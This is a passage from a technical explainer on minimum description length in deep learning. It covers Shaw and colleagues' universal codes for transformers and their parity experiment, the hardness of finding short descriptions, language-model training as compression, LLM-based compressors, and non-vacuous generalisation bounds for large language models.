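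CompressARC never came close to the best scores on these puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. That entry uses a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as CompressARC, to write and test programs for each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games with unstated rules, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves, and 70.3% with the standard set-up.

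Systems without pretraining have improved too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch, which scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Unlike CompressARC, it learned from other puzzles as well as the one it was solving. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used an evolutionary search instead of a neural network to find the programs that best compress each puzzle. The search solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

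## Description-length objectives for transformers, and why training misses their minimum

Each weight code described so far can express only some kinds of regularity. The fraction code shortens round numbers, for example, and a Gaussian-mixture prior shortens weights that cluster around a few values. If a network captures a pattern in the data with weights that are regular in some other way, its description stays long and MDL may reject it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), Peter Shaw and colleagues at Google looked for an objective that would reward a transformer for any regularity a computer program can express. They proved that such objectives exist and built one that suits gradient descent, but training from random weights ended far from the objective's minimum.

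### A universal two-part code

Shaw and colleagues define a two-part code by a set of hypotheses, such as all settings of a network's weights, a rule that turns each hypothesis into a function giving probabilities for the labels, and a prior over the hypotheses. Let L_M(Y|X) be the shortest total length that code M allows for a hypothesis and the labels Y, when Alice and Bob both have the inputs X. The code M is universal if, for every other two-part code M′, there is a constant c such that

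L_M(Y|X) < L_M′(Y|X) + c

for every dataset. The universal codes for coins compete only with the members of one family, and their regret grows with the number of tosses. Here the competitors are all two-part codes with computable functions, and c doesn't grow with the data.

One such code uses computer programs as its hypotheses and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ). Its shortest total is

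the minimum over functions f of K(f) − log2 p(Y|X; f),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. No rival code can do much better, for the same reason as in the invariance theorem: a program can begin with a decoder for the rival code, whose length is the same for every dataset.

A code for network weights can also be universal if the network can compute every such function. Universality requires only that, for each function, at least one setting of the weights has a description about as short as the shortest program for that function. Other settings that compute the same function may take far more bits. Shaw and colleagues point out that a universal code may therefore be a poor way to compare networks trained with some other objective, since training could have ended at a setting with a long description.

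### A transformer that runs a program

A real transformer has a fixed number of layers and a limited input length, so it can't compute every function. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes, one for each limit on running time and memory. They call the family asymptotically optimal if each code's shortest description is at most a constant longer than the best description that uses a program within that code's limit. As the limits rise, more programs qualify and the bound falls towards the minimum of a universal code.

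Their proof makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine, which follows a fixed table of rules while moving a head along tapes of symbols. A transformer processes a row of positions in successive layers. In each layer, attention lets the positions read from one another, and a small network called an MLP then updates each position separately. In the construction, each position holds a tape cell. The program sits at the front of the input in "prompt tokens", whose embeddings (the learned numbers that represent them) store each bit of the program as 1 or −1. The other weights interpret it:

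1. Attention finds the symbols under the heads and the cells next to them.
2. The MLP applies the matching rule, which may change a symbol, move a head or put the machine in a new state.
3. The next layer, which has the same weights, carries out the next step.
4. After the machine halts, two more layers convert its output into scores for the labels.

Shaw and colleagues generate the weights with ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformers. Their prior gives the weights for an ℓ-bit program a probability of 2^(−ℓ) and all other weights a probability of zero. The weights for a 500-bit program therefore take 500 bits to encode, even if the transformer has room for a million-bit program.

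### What the guarantee leaves out

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the constant can outweigh everything else when the dataset is small. For example, Alice can send 100,000 yes-or-no labels in 100,000 bits without a model, so a constant of 100,000 bits would make the guarantee useless for that dataset.

The construction is also inefficient. It carries out one step per layer, so a million-step program needs a million layers, and it does not use a transformer's ability to do many calculations at once. Shaw and colleagues see it mainly as a way to prove a worst-case bound, and recommend priors that also allow other kinds of solution. They suggest that a transformer could take more steps by writing more intermediate text, without extra layers. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function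 if the prompt describes the right Turing machine. Its context window, the amount of text it can use at once, must grow with the memory the task requires.

The guarantee applies only to the shortest description and provides no method for finding it. With the prior above, gradient descent has no slope to follow, because any weights that don't correspond to a program have infinite description length. Getting close to the minimum would still help. *Notes on the Inductive Reasoning Ability of Transformers (approximate MDL perspective)* (Li, 2026) reports a bound on total squared prediction error that depends on how many bits longer the chosen model's description is than the shortest one.

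### A version for gradient descent

To get an objective with a usable gradient, Shaw and colleagues use the variational code with an adjustable Gaussian-mixture prior, which they prove can also be asymptotically optimal. In the proof, the prior for the program bits has two very narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, each with half the probability. A weight that stores a program bit lies on one of the peaks and takes one bit to encode. A weight beyond the end of the program can keep both peaks, and it takes no bits because its distribution matches the prior. A 500-bit program in a prompt with room for a million bits therefore takes only 500 bits, plus a constant for the interpreter.

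That constant stays fixed only if all layers share the same weights and each column of the prompt embeddings shares one prior. Otherwise, extra layers would add weights to describe, and extra prompt tokens would add parameters to the prior.

Distributions with two peaks are hard to train, so Shaw and colleagues also analysed simpler two-part codes, in which Alice can choose a prompt just long enough for the program and tell Bob the prompt's length. The table shows how the upper bound on the model's description length changes as they remove parts of the method. Here ℓ is the program's length, S is the maximum prompt length and T is the maximum number of steps. Every bound omits a constant.

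| Quantised weights | Prompt length fitted to program | Layers share weights | Bound on the model's description, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ℓ + log2 S |
| No | Yes | Yes | A multiple of ℓ, plus log2 S |
| No | No | Yes | A multiple of S |
| No | No | No | A multiple of S, plus a multiple of T |

With a 500-bit program and a maximum prompt length of a million, the first bound is 520 bits. Without quantisation, each weight that stores one program bit takes more than one bit to describe. If the prompt length is also fixed, Alice has to describe a million prompt weights, nearly all of them unused.

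The first row is encouraging for methods that search for a good prompt and leave the rest of the network unchanged, although Shaw and colleagues did not analyse pretrained language models. They also tried putting the program in the MLP's weights. The number of weights then grew with the square of the program's length, and the weight matrices had too little redundancy for low-rank factorisation, a standard compression method, to work well. This result is less encouraging because engineers usually enlarge transformers by adding weights to the layers instead of lengthening a learned prompt.

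### The parity test

Shaw and colleagues tested the variational objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 digits. The longer strings test whether a network has learned the rule, because one that has memorised patterns in short strings should fail on them.

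They used ALTA to build a correct transformer by hand. It reads one digit of the string per layer and flips a stored bit whenever that digit is 1. Its 42 layers are enough for the longest test strings. The algorithm is in the attention and MLP weights, so the network doesn't imitate a Turing machine and effectively doesn't use its prompt tokens. Comparing it with trained networks makes it possible to judge the objective separately from the search, as in the experiments with small recurrent networks.

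| Starting weights | Objective | KL divergence, bits | Training labels, bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Handmade | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The handmade network scores far better on the objective, with a description more than 3,000 times shorter than that of the network trained from random weights. The trained network's accuracy on longer strings is only four percentage points higher than with ordinary training, on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

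Training did not even match the description length of a useless network whose weights are all zero, which would give both answers equal probability. Under a prior with a narrow peak at zero, that network's weights would take almost no bits and the labels would take 100,000, making its description 28 times shorter than the one training found. In Hinton and van Camp's experiment, a useless network had the shortest description. In the parity test, the correct network's description is more than 100 times shorter than the useless one's, but training reached neither.

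Shaw and colleagues scaled the KL term to match the small batches used in training, so the objective was close to the real code length. The result still depended on the optimiser. The figures above come from Adam. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached a shorter total, about 2.6 million bits, but used 158,000 bits for the labels, more than it takes to send the labels without a model. Its accuracy on longer strings was 49.6%. A shorter description doesn't necessarily come with better predictions this far from the minimum.

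### A prior with one peak

To investigate the failure, Shaw and colleagues used a much smaller network with 16 hidden units, which only had to copy four binary inputs to its outputs. A handmade solution used just three weight values, 20, −10 and 0, and took 99 bits to describe in total. The best result from random weights took 337 bits, although that network copied its inputs perfectly. When they applied the KL term at full strength, the weights took only 3 bits, but accuracy fell to 54%.

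The best prior for the handmade weights has narrow peaks at the values those weights take. The prior could have three peaks, but training from random weights merged them into a single broad one. Under a broad prior, a precisely specified weight takes many bits to encode, whatever its value, so reusing the same few values saves no bits.

One plausible explanation is that the weights and the prior have to change together. Random weights are scattered, so a single broad curve describes them better than a few narrow peaks. But once the prior is broad, it does little to pull the weights toward particular values, so no peaks form. Ullrich and colleagues started from trained weights and had the opposite problem, because their curves narrowed too early.

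Shaw and colleagues call the merging of the peaks "one potential culprit". They observed it in the small network and did not show that preventing it would fix the transformer. Parity may also be unusually hard to learn, because changing any one digit changes the answer. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that transformers' loss landscapes are biased towards functions that are less sensitive to single digits. But training also failed to find the short description for copying four digits, which does not have this difficulty.

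### How hard the search can be

A better optimiser would still face limits. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. With a limit on running time, a computer could in principle try every program up to a given length, but for 500-bit programs that means up to 2^500 attempts.

Computer scientists ask whether some method could always avoid such exhaustive search. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of NP. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

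Deciding whether a short program can print a given string within a time limit is in NP, because a proposed program can be checked by running it. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that nobody knows whether this problem is NP-hard, but no fast method can solve it if secure cryptography is possible. A cryptographic generator can turn a secret 128-bit key into a million digits that look random. The key and the generator form a short description of those digits, so a fast method that always detected short descriptions would distinguish the digits from truly random ones and break the generator.

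The search is NP-hard even for some very simple models, such as finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) proves that finding the smallest automaton that accepts one given set of strings and rejects another is NP-hard for strings of 0s and 1s. It also cites a 1993 result by Pitt and Warmuth that even finding an automaton within any polynomial factor of the smallest size is intractable. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String*, show that the problem remains NP-complete when all the examples are beginnings of one string.

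Similar results hold for richer models. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that finding the smallest logic circuit consistent with given examples is NP-hard, under a definition that allows randomised methods. Training a network first and simplifying it afterwards doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given set of weights lies close to one whose function a smaller network could reproduce exactly.

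These hardness results don't explain the failure on parity, because they show only that no fast method is likely to work on every dataset, and many datasets may still be easy. An automaton with two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", solves parity. With a fixed starting state, there are only 64 two-state automata that read 0s and 1s, and a computer could test all of them almost instantly. The short solution is therefore easy to find by searching automata, but gradient descent didn't find it among the transformer's weights. A better optimiser, starting point or prior might solve this problem without contradicting any hardness result.

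### Weight decay, starting points and architecture

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, but no follow-up seems to have improved the optimisation or tested the objective on larger tasks yet. Related work has looked at whether ordinary training methods can lead to simple solutions.

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat studies weight decay, the standard practice of shrinking weights during training, in transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. If the shortest program for a function has length K, the smallest weight penalty for a transformer that computes it, measured in units of that step, approaches K/log2 K as K grows. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight in a large network can itself encode many bits.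 With the right weight-decay coefficient, the best solution compresses the data nearly as well as the best program.

This need not conflict with the finding that an L2 penalty favours an inexact counter over an exact one, because that comparison used a network of fixed size and a function with a very short program, while Musat's result applies to ever longer programs and lets the network grow. Even a million-bit program is far from the limit. K/log2 K is then about 50,000, but the formula in Musat's construction gives about 375,000 nonzero weights. The theorem describes only the best possible solution, not whether training reaches it.

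In practice, weight decay can make generalisation to longer inputs worse. In the main experiment of *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers trained with weight decay handled long inputs best after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then deteriorated. Those trained without it peaked at 44,000 steps, with a best score 55% higher on a test of long inputs, but eventually deteriorated too. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem substantially.

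The starting weights can determine which solution training finds. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort sequences of a fixed length. The networks learned one of two methods, and the researchers could steer training towards either by choosing the starting weights. Both methods reached almost zero training loss, but only the one that used both attention layers to sort also worked on longer sequences. When the task was to find the smallest number in a sequence, however, the method that used both layers generalised worse, so these results do not support a single rule for choosing starting weights.

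Changing the architecture can also make a simple rule easier to find. The model in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* passes information between neighbouring positions and applies the same rule at every position. After training on parity with 16-digit strings, it was perfectly accurate on strings of up to a million digits. The researchers had built much of the solution's regularity into the architecture, so this result didn't require a description-length objective.

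## What next-token training already compresses

Language models are trained without any penalty on the length of their own description, yet they are far more capable than the small networks that researchers have trained with one. One could therefore object that the ordinary loss is enough and no new objective is needed. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) write in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, "current language model training protocols use a maximum-compression objective". This is largely right for a single pass over the training text.

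### A training run as a code for its corpus

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts each token of a large corpus from the tokens before it. The software measures the loss on each batch of text before adjusting the weights to reduce it. If every batch is new, each loss comes from a model that has not yet trained on that batch. The sum of these losses over the whole run is therefore a prequential code length for the corpus.

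In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes this total as the area under the training loss curve. Suppose a model is trained on a trillion tokens, seeing each once, and its loss averages 2.8 bits per token and ends at 2.5. Alice can send Bob the corpus in 2.8 trillion bits, plus the training program, and Bob also ends up with the trained model.

Alice can use arithmetic coding to turn the predictions into bits. She starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a share of it equal to its probability. She keeps the share of the token that occurs, divides that share the same way for the next token, and so on. After a token with probability 1/4 and another with probability 1/2, an eighth of the interval is left, and 3 bits are enough to identify it.

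Some programs compress files in this way. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors by how far they shrink the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, counting the size of the decompression program. In March 2026 the leader was nncp, a transformer that learns while it compresses. It reduced the file to 107 million bytes, including 0.6 million for the decompressor, while gzip, a standard compression program, needed 323 million. But nncp took almost three days to compress the file and almost as long to restore it, because the receiver has to repeat the training, whereas gzip restored the file in 17 seconds.

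### What the summed loss leaves out

The equivalence ends when the model sees the same text again. If the model trains on its trillion tokens a second time, with an average loss of 2.4 bits, Alice has nothing to send, because Bob already has the text. Adding the second pass to the total would count the corpus twice, and reporting only the 2.4 bits would leave out what the weights learned from the first pass. With enough passes, a large network can memorise the corpus and bring its loss close to zero, like the lookup table for MNIST. Alice and Bob may still train repeatedly on text Bob has already decoded, but only the first loss on each token counts towards the code length.

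The loss also doesn't cover the choice of architecture, tokeniser and learning rate. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) points out that a complete description must include the learning algorithm. In pretraining, the algorithm adds very little to the total length, since even a ten-megabyte training program takes only 80 million bits. But gradient descent adjusts only the weights, so engineers have to choose everything else by comparing runs.

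Engineers usually compare models by their final loss. Because of the catch-up phenomenon, this can favour a different model from the one with the shorter code length. If one model averages 2.7 bits over the run and ends at 2.6, while another averages 2.8 and ends at 2.5, the first gives the shorter code for the corpus. The second will make better predictions from then on, so engineers have good reason to prefer it.

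After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with rewards, for example to produce answers people prefer or correct solutions to problems. This stage doesn't minimise the code length of any text. Suppose that people answer a question in two ways equally often, and that the pretrained model gives each answer a probability of 1/2. Each answer then takes 1 bit to encode. If rewards for the first answer raise its probability to 0.99, the second takes 6.6 bits, and the average for the answers people write rises to 3.3 bits. The model may have become more useful, but it compresses human answers less well.

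Many such methods also penalise the KL divergence from the pretrained model. This divergence is the number of extra bits needed to encode the new model's own answers with the pretrained model's code. Penalising it limits how far the model drifts, but does not shorten the description of the weights or the corpus.

### Compressing images and sound with a text model

Delétang and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of the link between prediction and compression. They used language models with fixed weights to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The largest model, Chinchilla 70B, had been trained mainly on text. The table gives compressed sizes as a percentage of the original.

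| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG, for images | – | 58.5 | – | – |
| FLAC, for audio | – | – | 30.3 | – |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

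The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, lower than the figures in its results. On either set of figures, a text model compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model picks up patterns in the data as it processes them, without changing its weights. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

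The last column reverses the ranking. At 2 bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the data. It saves about a tenth of a byte per byte of image data compared with PNG, so Alice would have to send more than 1,300 gigabytes of similar images before the savings exceeded the size of the model.

Later measurements make the audio result look less general. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, note that the earlier work used 8-bit sound, while CDs use 16 bits per sample and studios often use 24. They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on 12 sets of recordings. Even when its weights weren't counted in the compressed size, it beat FLAC on only one set, a collection of spoken digits in 8-bit sound. It reduced 16-bit commercial music to 79% of its original size, while FLAC reduced it to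 57%. A much smaller transformer trained on audio beat FLAC on all the 16-bit recordings, but not on 24-bit music. Long and colleagues suggest that the last few bits of each 24-bit sample are mostly inaudible noise, for which FLAC's simple code may already be nearly ideal.

Small transformers can compress data better than standard compressors even when the size of their weights is included. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained models of 0.8 to 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, then used them to compress a gigabyte of each type of data from sources the models had not seen. For audio, the best total, including the model, was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. However, the models beat standard compressors only on types of data they had trained on, so compressing unfamiliar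 types well seems to require a much larger model.

Large models still compress new text very well if Bob already has them. Greene tested the Qwen3 models on news articles from 2026, a year after the models' release. The version with 14 billion weights needed 0.60 bits per byte of text, compared with 2.47 for zstd, a modern general-purpose compressor. Including the weights, at one byte each, raised the model's figure to about 112,000 bits per byte, because the weights' 112 billion bits were spread over a sample of only a million bytes. Even the smallest model, with 600 million weights, would need about 2.9 gigabytes of such articles to beat zstd once its weights are counted. Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, found that a language model compressed unstructured English text at worst less than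 half as effectively as plain English. They judge such models highly impractical as compressors because compression takes so much time and computing power.

### When the weights are 3% of the message

Pretraining uses far more text than these tests. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, takes about 1.1 trillion bits. At a loss of 2.5 bits per token, the trained model would encode a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in another 37.5 trillion bits. That loss is realistic, since Greene's 0.60 bits per byte comes to 2.4 bits for a four-byte token. The weights therefore make up about 3% of this two-part code.

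An explicit penalty on the weights can therefore save little. Describing all the weights takes 0.075 bits per token of the corpus. A penalty that halved this would shorten the total description length only if it raised the loss by less than 0.037 bits per token, or 1.5%. With a better code for the weights, the penalty could save even less.

Much of the 37.5 trillion bits is unpredictability that no model can remove, so the share alone could mislead. A fairer test is whether extra weights save more bits than they add. In Greene's news sample, going from 4 to 14 billion weights saved 0.056 bits per byte, or about 0.22 bits per token. If that held for 15 trillion tokens, it would save 3.4 trillion bits, about 21 times as many as the extra weights take. MDL would then choose the larger model, as the ordinary loss does.

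With less data, the balance changes. The next table keeps the 70 billion weights and, for simplicity, the loss of 2.5 bits per token.

| Tokens | Bits for the data | Weights' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 37.5 trillion | 3% |
| 1 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 31% |
| 100 billion | 250 billion | 82% |
| 1 billion | 2.5 billion | 99.8% |

At 100 billion tokens, the model and data together take about 1.4 trillion bits. At the rate Greene measured on news, zstd would compress the same data to only about 1 trillion bits. Adapting a model to a specialised task may involve just a few million tokens, so penalising the description length of the weight changes could matter a great deal.

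### Simplicity without a penalty

Even when data are scarce, a penalty may be unnecessary if ordinary training already favours simple functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a good learner should be able to represent almost anything but prefer simple solutions among those that fit. One example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with each power of x. It fits a straight line to linear data and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same degree, whatever the amount of data.

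Wilson argues that large networks have a similar preference without an explicit penalty, because simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights. If one function that fits the data takes up a thousandth of that space and another a millionth, random guessing will find the first a thousand times as often. In a code based on these shares, the first takes about 10 bits and the second about 20. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until a network fitted its training data. These networks generalised about as well as conventionally trained ones, which suggests that much of the preference comes from the architecture rather than gradient descent.

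Wilson also reports that larger models can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, but this depends on the compression method. The random-subspace code of Lotfi and colleagues favoured image classifiers with fewer weights.

Elmoznino and colleagues make a more specific argument about in-context learning. When a prompt contains a series of examples, the model predicts each one from those before it, so its summed loss is a prequential code length for the examples. The model's activations serve as the trained weights. Training on many such series rewards a model for learning from few examples, which favours simple explanations.

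Researchers trained some transformers to predict the next point in a series drawn from a randomly chosen function, and others to reproduce a point already in the series. Both kinds predicted new points equally well when the series was long, but the next-point models did better when it was short, by a larger margin on harder tasks. Given 15 noisy points from a simple curve, the models trained to reproduce past points fitted the noise with high powers of x, while the next-point models stayed closer to the true curve.

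With few examples, the next-point models also beat networks trained from scratch by gradient descent, even those with the usual regularisation. The advantage disappeared with more data, and on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, gradient descent eventually did better. GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, did worse on this game than a baseline that only counted how often each answer had occurred. A low average code length over the training tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a short code for an unfamiliar one. The preference also concerns the rule that the model infers from its prompt, and the model's weights may still take many bits to describe.

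### Smooth functions and short programs

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where the built-in preference for simple functions does harm. They focused on the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its summed input. Earlier work had traced much of the preference to the common choice, ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Teney and colleagues used a program to design new activation functions. An inner loop trained a network with a given function, and an outer loop changed the function to improve accuracy on data held back from training.

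For image classification, the program found functions very close to those already in use, with little gain in accuracy. For other tasks, it found irregular functions that worked better. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but the new functions closed the gap. They also helped with predicting a digit's value as a number and with some algorithmic tasks. The improvements came with more complex learned functions.

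Complexity here means how much a network's output rises and falls as its input moves from one example to another. A function can be complex in this sense and still have a short description. The rule that shops close on Sundays is short, but its output jumps between Saturday and Sunday. Parity is an extreme case because it flips whenever a single digit changes. A preference for smooth functions can therefore lead a network away from the shortest description, but trained LSTMs also drift away from exact counting, which shows that this preference is not the only obstacle.

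Teney and colleagues also studied shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy but unreliable clue. MDL offers less protection here because the shortest description of a small dataset may rely on the same clue, as in the earlier example of colour and shape. These experiments used small networks, so they don't show how strongly the same preference affects large language models.

### Training as lossy compression

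All the codes so far are lossless, so Bob recovers every label or token exactly. Lossy compression discards details that don't matter for some purpose. In *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (2026), Conklin gives the example of a 25-megabyte photograph that takes only 3 megabytes as a JPEG, which drops colour variations people hardly notice.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining compresses text in this sense. They compare two measures of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Complexity is the information the activations carry about the input, and expressivity is the information they carry about the text that follows. Ideally, a model would keep only what helps it predict. If it keeps 10 bits about the input and 6 of them help, the ratio of expressivity to complexity is 0.6. Discarding 3 of the other 4 bits raises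 the ratio to about 0.86.

To estimate these quantities, they scaled all activation vectors to the same length and matched each one against a set of random directions, giving closer directions more weight instead of picking only the closest. They then measured how much the distribution over directions narrowed once they knew the current token or the last few tokens.

They applied this to saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open language models. In the 7-billion-weight version, both quantities first rose. As the loss levelled off, the model began to discard information about the input and moved towards the ideal ratio of 1. The 32-billion-weight version followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-weight version fluctuated and slowly moved away from it.

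Across 47 open models, a higher ratio correlated with better average results on six benchmarks, at 0.52. Expressivity alone had almost no relation to the results. The amount of information that activations carried about which of two answers people preferred had a stronger correlation, at 0.76.

This is evidence that large models discard irrelevant detail without an explicit penalty, but it doesn't measure the models' description length. The activations could carry little unnecessary information about a sentence while the weights that produce them take trillions of bits. The ratio also doesn't depend on how much information a model keeps, so a model that kept one useful bit and nothing else would score a perfect 1. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on the sample of text and may not match the true values.

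Conklin and colleagues also compared models before and after the later stages of training. In two model families, this training could increase the information about human preferences while hardly changing complexity. They suggest that pretraining does most of the compression and that later training changes which information the models keep.

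## How short is the description of a large language model?

Storing a language model's 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 1.1 trillion bits, but the model's shortest description could be far smaller. Quantised weights and the prequential code both still work at this scale, but neither estimates that length well. Quantised weights take more bits as the model grows, and the prequential code takes more bits as the text gets longer, even if the model learns nothing new.

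### Rounded weights and recorded text

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model, usually to make it cheaper to run. The best methods use 4 bits per weight or fewer with little loss of accuracy, but going much lower is difficult. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) applied two one-bit methods to Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights. Several of the resulting perplexities were above 100, a level at which a model is nearly unusable. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, so 100 corresponds to 6.6 bits. *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did much better. It quantised a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to about 1 bit per weight, with a perplexity of 13.8 on Wikipedia text, and a smaller model to about 0.8 bits per weight.

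Even at such low rates, the total is the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. Suppose Alice draws a billion random weights from a seed and then trains the network on a single sentence. If Bob has the training program, he can reproduce the network from the seed and the sentence, which take only a few hundred bits. Quantisation at 1 bit per weight would take a billion bits. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) add in *Requential Coding* that such weights can't be rounded very far without changing the model's output.

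The prequential code works well for this example but badly for long, unpredictable text. If the corpus is a series of fair-coin tosses, a model that gives heads a probability of 1/2 has nothing more to learn, yet every toss adds a bit to the code. Real text has the same problem to a lesser degree. A model with 100 million weights that trains on 2 billion tokens, at an average loss of 5 bits per token, has a prequential code of 10 billion bits. That is 100 bits per weight, about three times the 32 bits that each unrounded weight takes. The regret is much smaller, but it isn't the length of a message from which Bob could rebuild the model.

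### The first guarantees

The Occam bound uses a model's description length to limit its loss on new data, which gives a practical reason to look for shorter codes. Earlier limits for language models were vacuous, meaning that they were no better than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous ones in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*.

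They counted each document as one example, because the bound requires independent examples and the tokens in a document depend on one another. The bound also requires a limit on the loss, but a token can take any number of bits if the model gives it almost no probability, so they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which received a small weight α. With 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and α = 0.1, no token can take more than 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to any token.

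SubLoRA is a method for training a language model from scratch so that it has a short description. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, two thin matrices of rank 4 contain 8,000 numbers instead of a million. SubLoRA generates these numbers from a smaller set of coordinates in a random subspace, so only the coordinates have to be described.

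The table shows the results for GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on a corpus of 9 billion tokens. Losses are in bits per token.

| Model | Guaranteed loss | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 15.62 | 15.62 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| GPT-2 trained with SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |

The guarantee is real, but it covers a model that often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary model wrote reasonable sentences, but its guarantee was useless. Larger versions of the first model, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly better guarantees of about 12 bits.

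*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to count tokens, rather than documents, as examples. It compares the actual loss on each token with the average loss over all the tokens that could have followed the same text. Over a long corpus, these differences average close to zero, even though the tokens depend on one another. A corpus has far more tokens than documents, so a much longer description of the model can still give a useful bound.

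This made special training unnecessary. Using published Llama 2 models quantised to 2 bits per weight and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, they guaranteed a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion weights, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion. Random guessing would give a loss of 14.97. The largest model got the weakest guarantee because its better predictions didn't make up for the bound's larger margin, which grows about 3.2 times when the number of weights grows tenfold.

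The guarantee also covers only new next tokens after passages already in the corpus, not new passages. It still reflects more than word frequencies, since the bound was 7.6 bits for GPT-2 and 10.5 bits for the best of the simple models that predict from only the last few tokens.

### When models and data grow together

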